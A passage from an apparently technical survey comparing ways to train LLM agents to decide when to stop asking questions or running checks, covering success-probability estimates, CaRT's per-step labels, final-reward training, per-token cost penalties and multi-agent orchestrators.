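Estimating the probability requires the simplest training data, because one outcome labels every step of a run. CaRT's labels take far more computation, since generating 50 diagnoses after each question means generating 1,000 for a 20-question conversation. Training on the final result needs no labels for individual steps, but the agent has to try different stopping points to learn which earn more reward. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) notes that the agent can learn little from points it rarely reaches.

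The probability is also the easiest target to reuse when prices change. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* warns that training a model's internal representation and its stopping rule together, on a reward that includes a price per token, ties the representation to that price. A separate estimate of success avoids this but doesn't, on its own, show what another check would add. The other two targets can teach this indirectly, because both depend on what happens if the agent continues.

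Varying the penalties for wrong answers and for further checks during training, and stating them in the prompt, would combine some of these advantages. He et al. did this for wrong answers, but their models had no option to run further checks. For systems in which one agent directs several others, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found no published method that directly trained the directing agent's decision to stop. The systems it covered stopped on an outside signal or at a fixed step limit.
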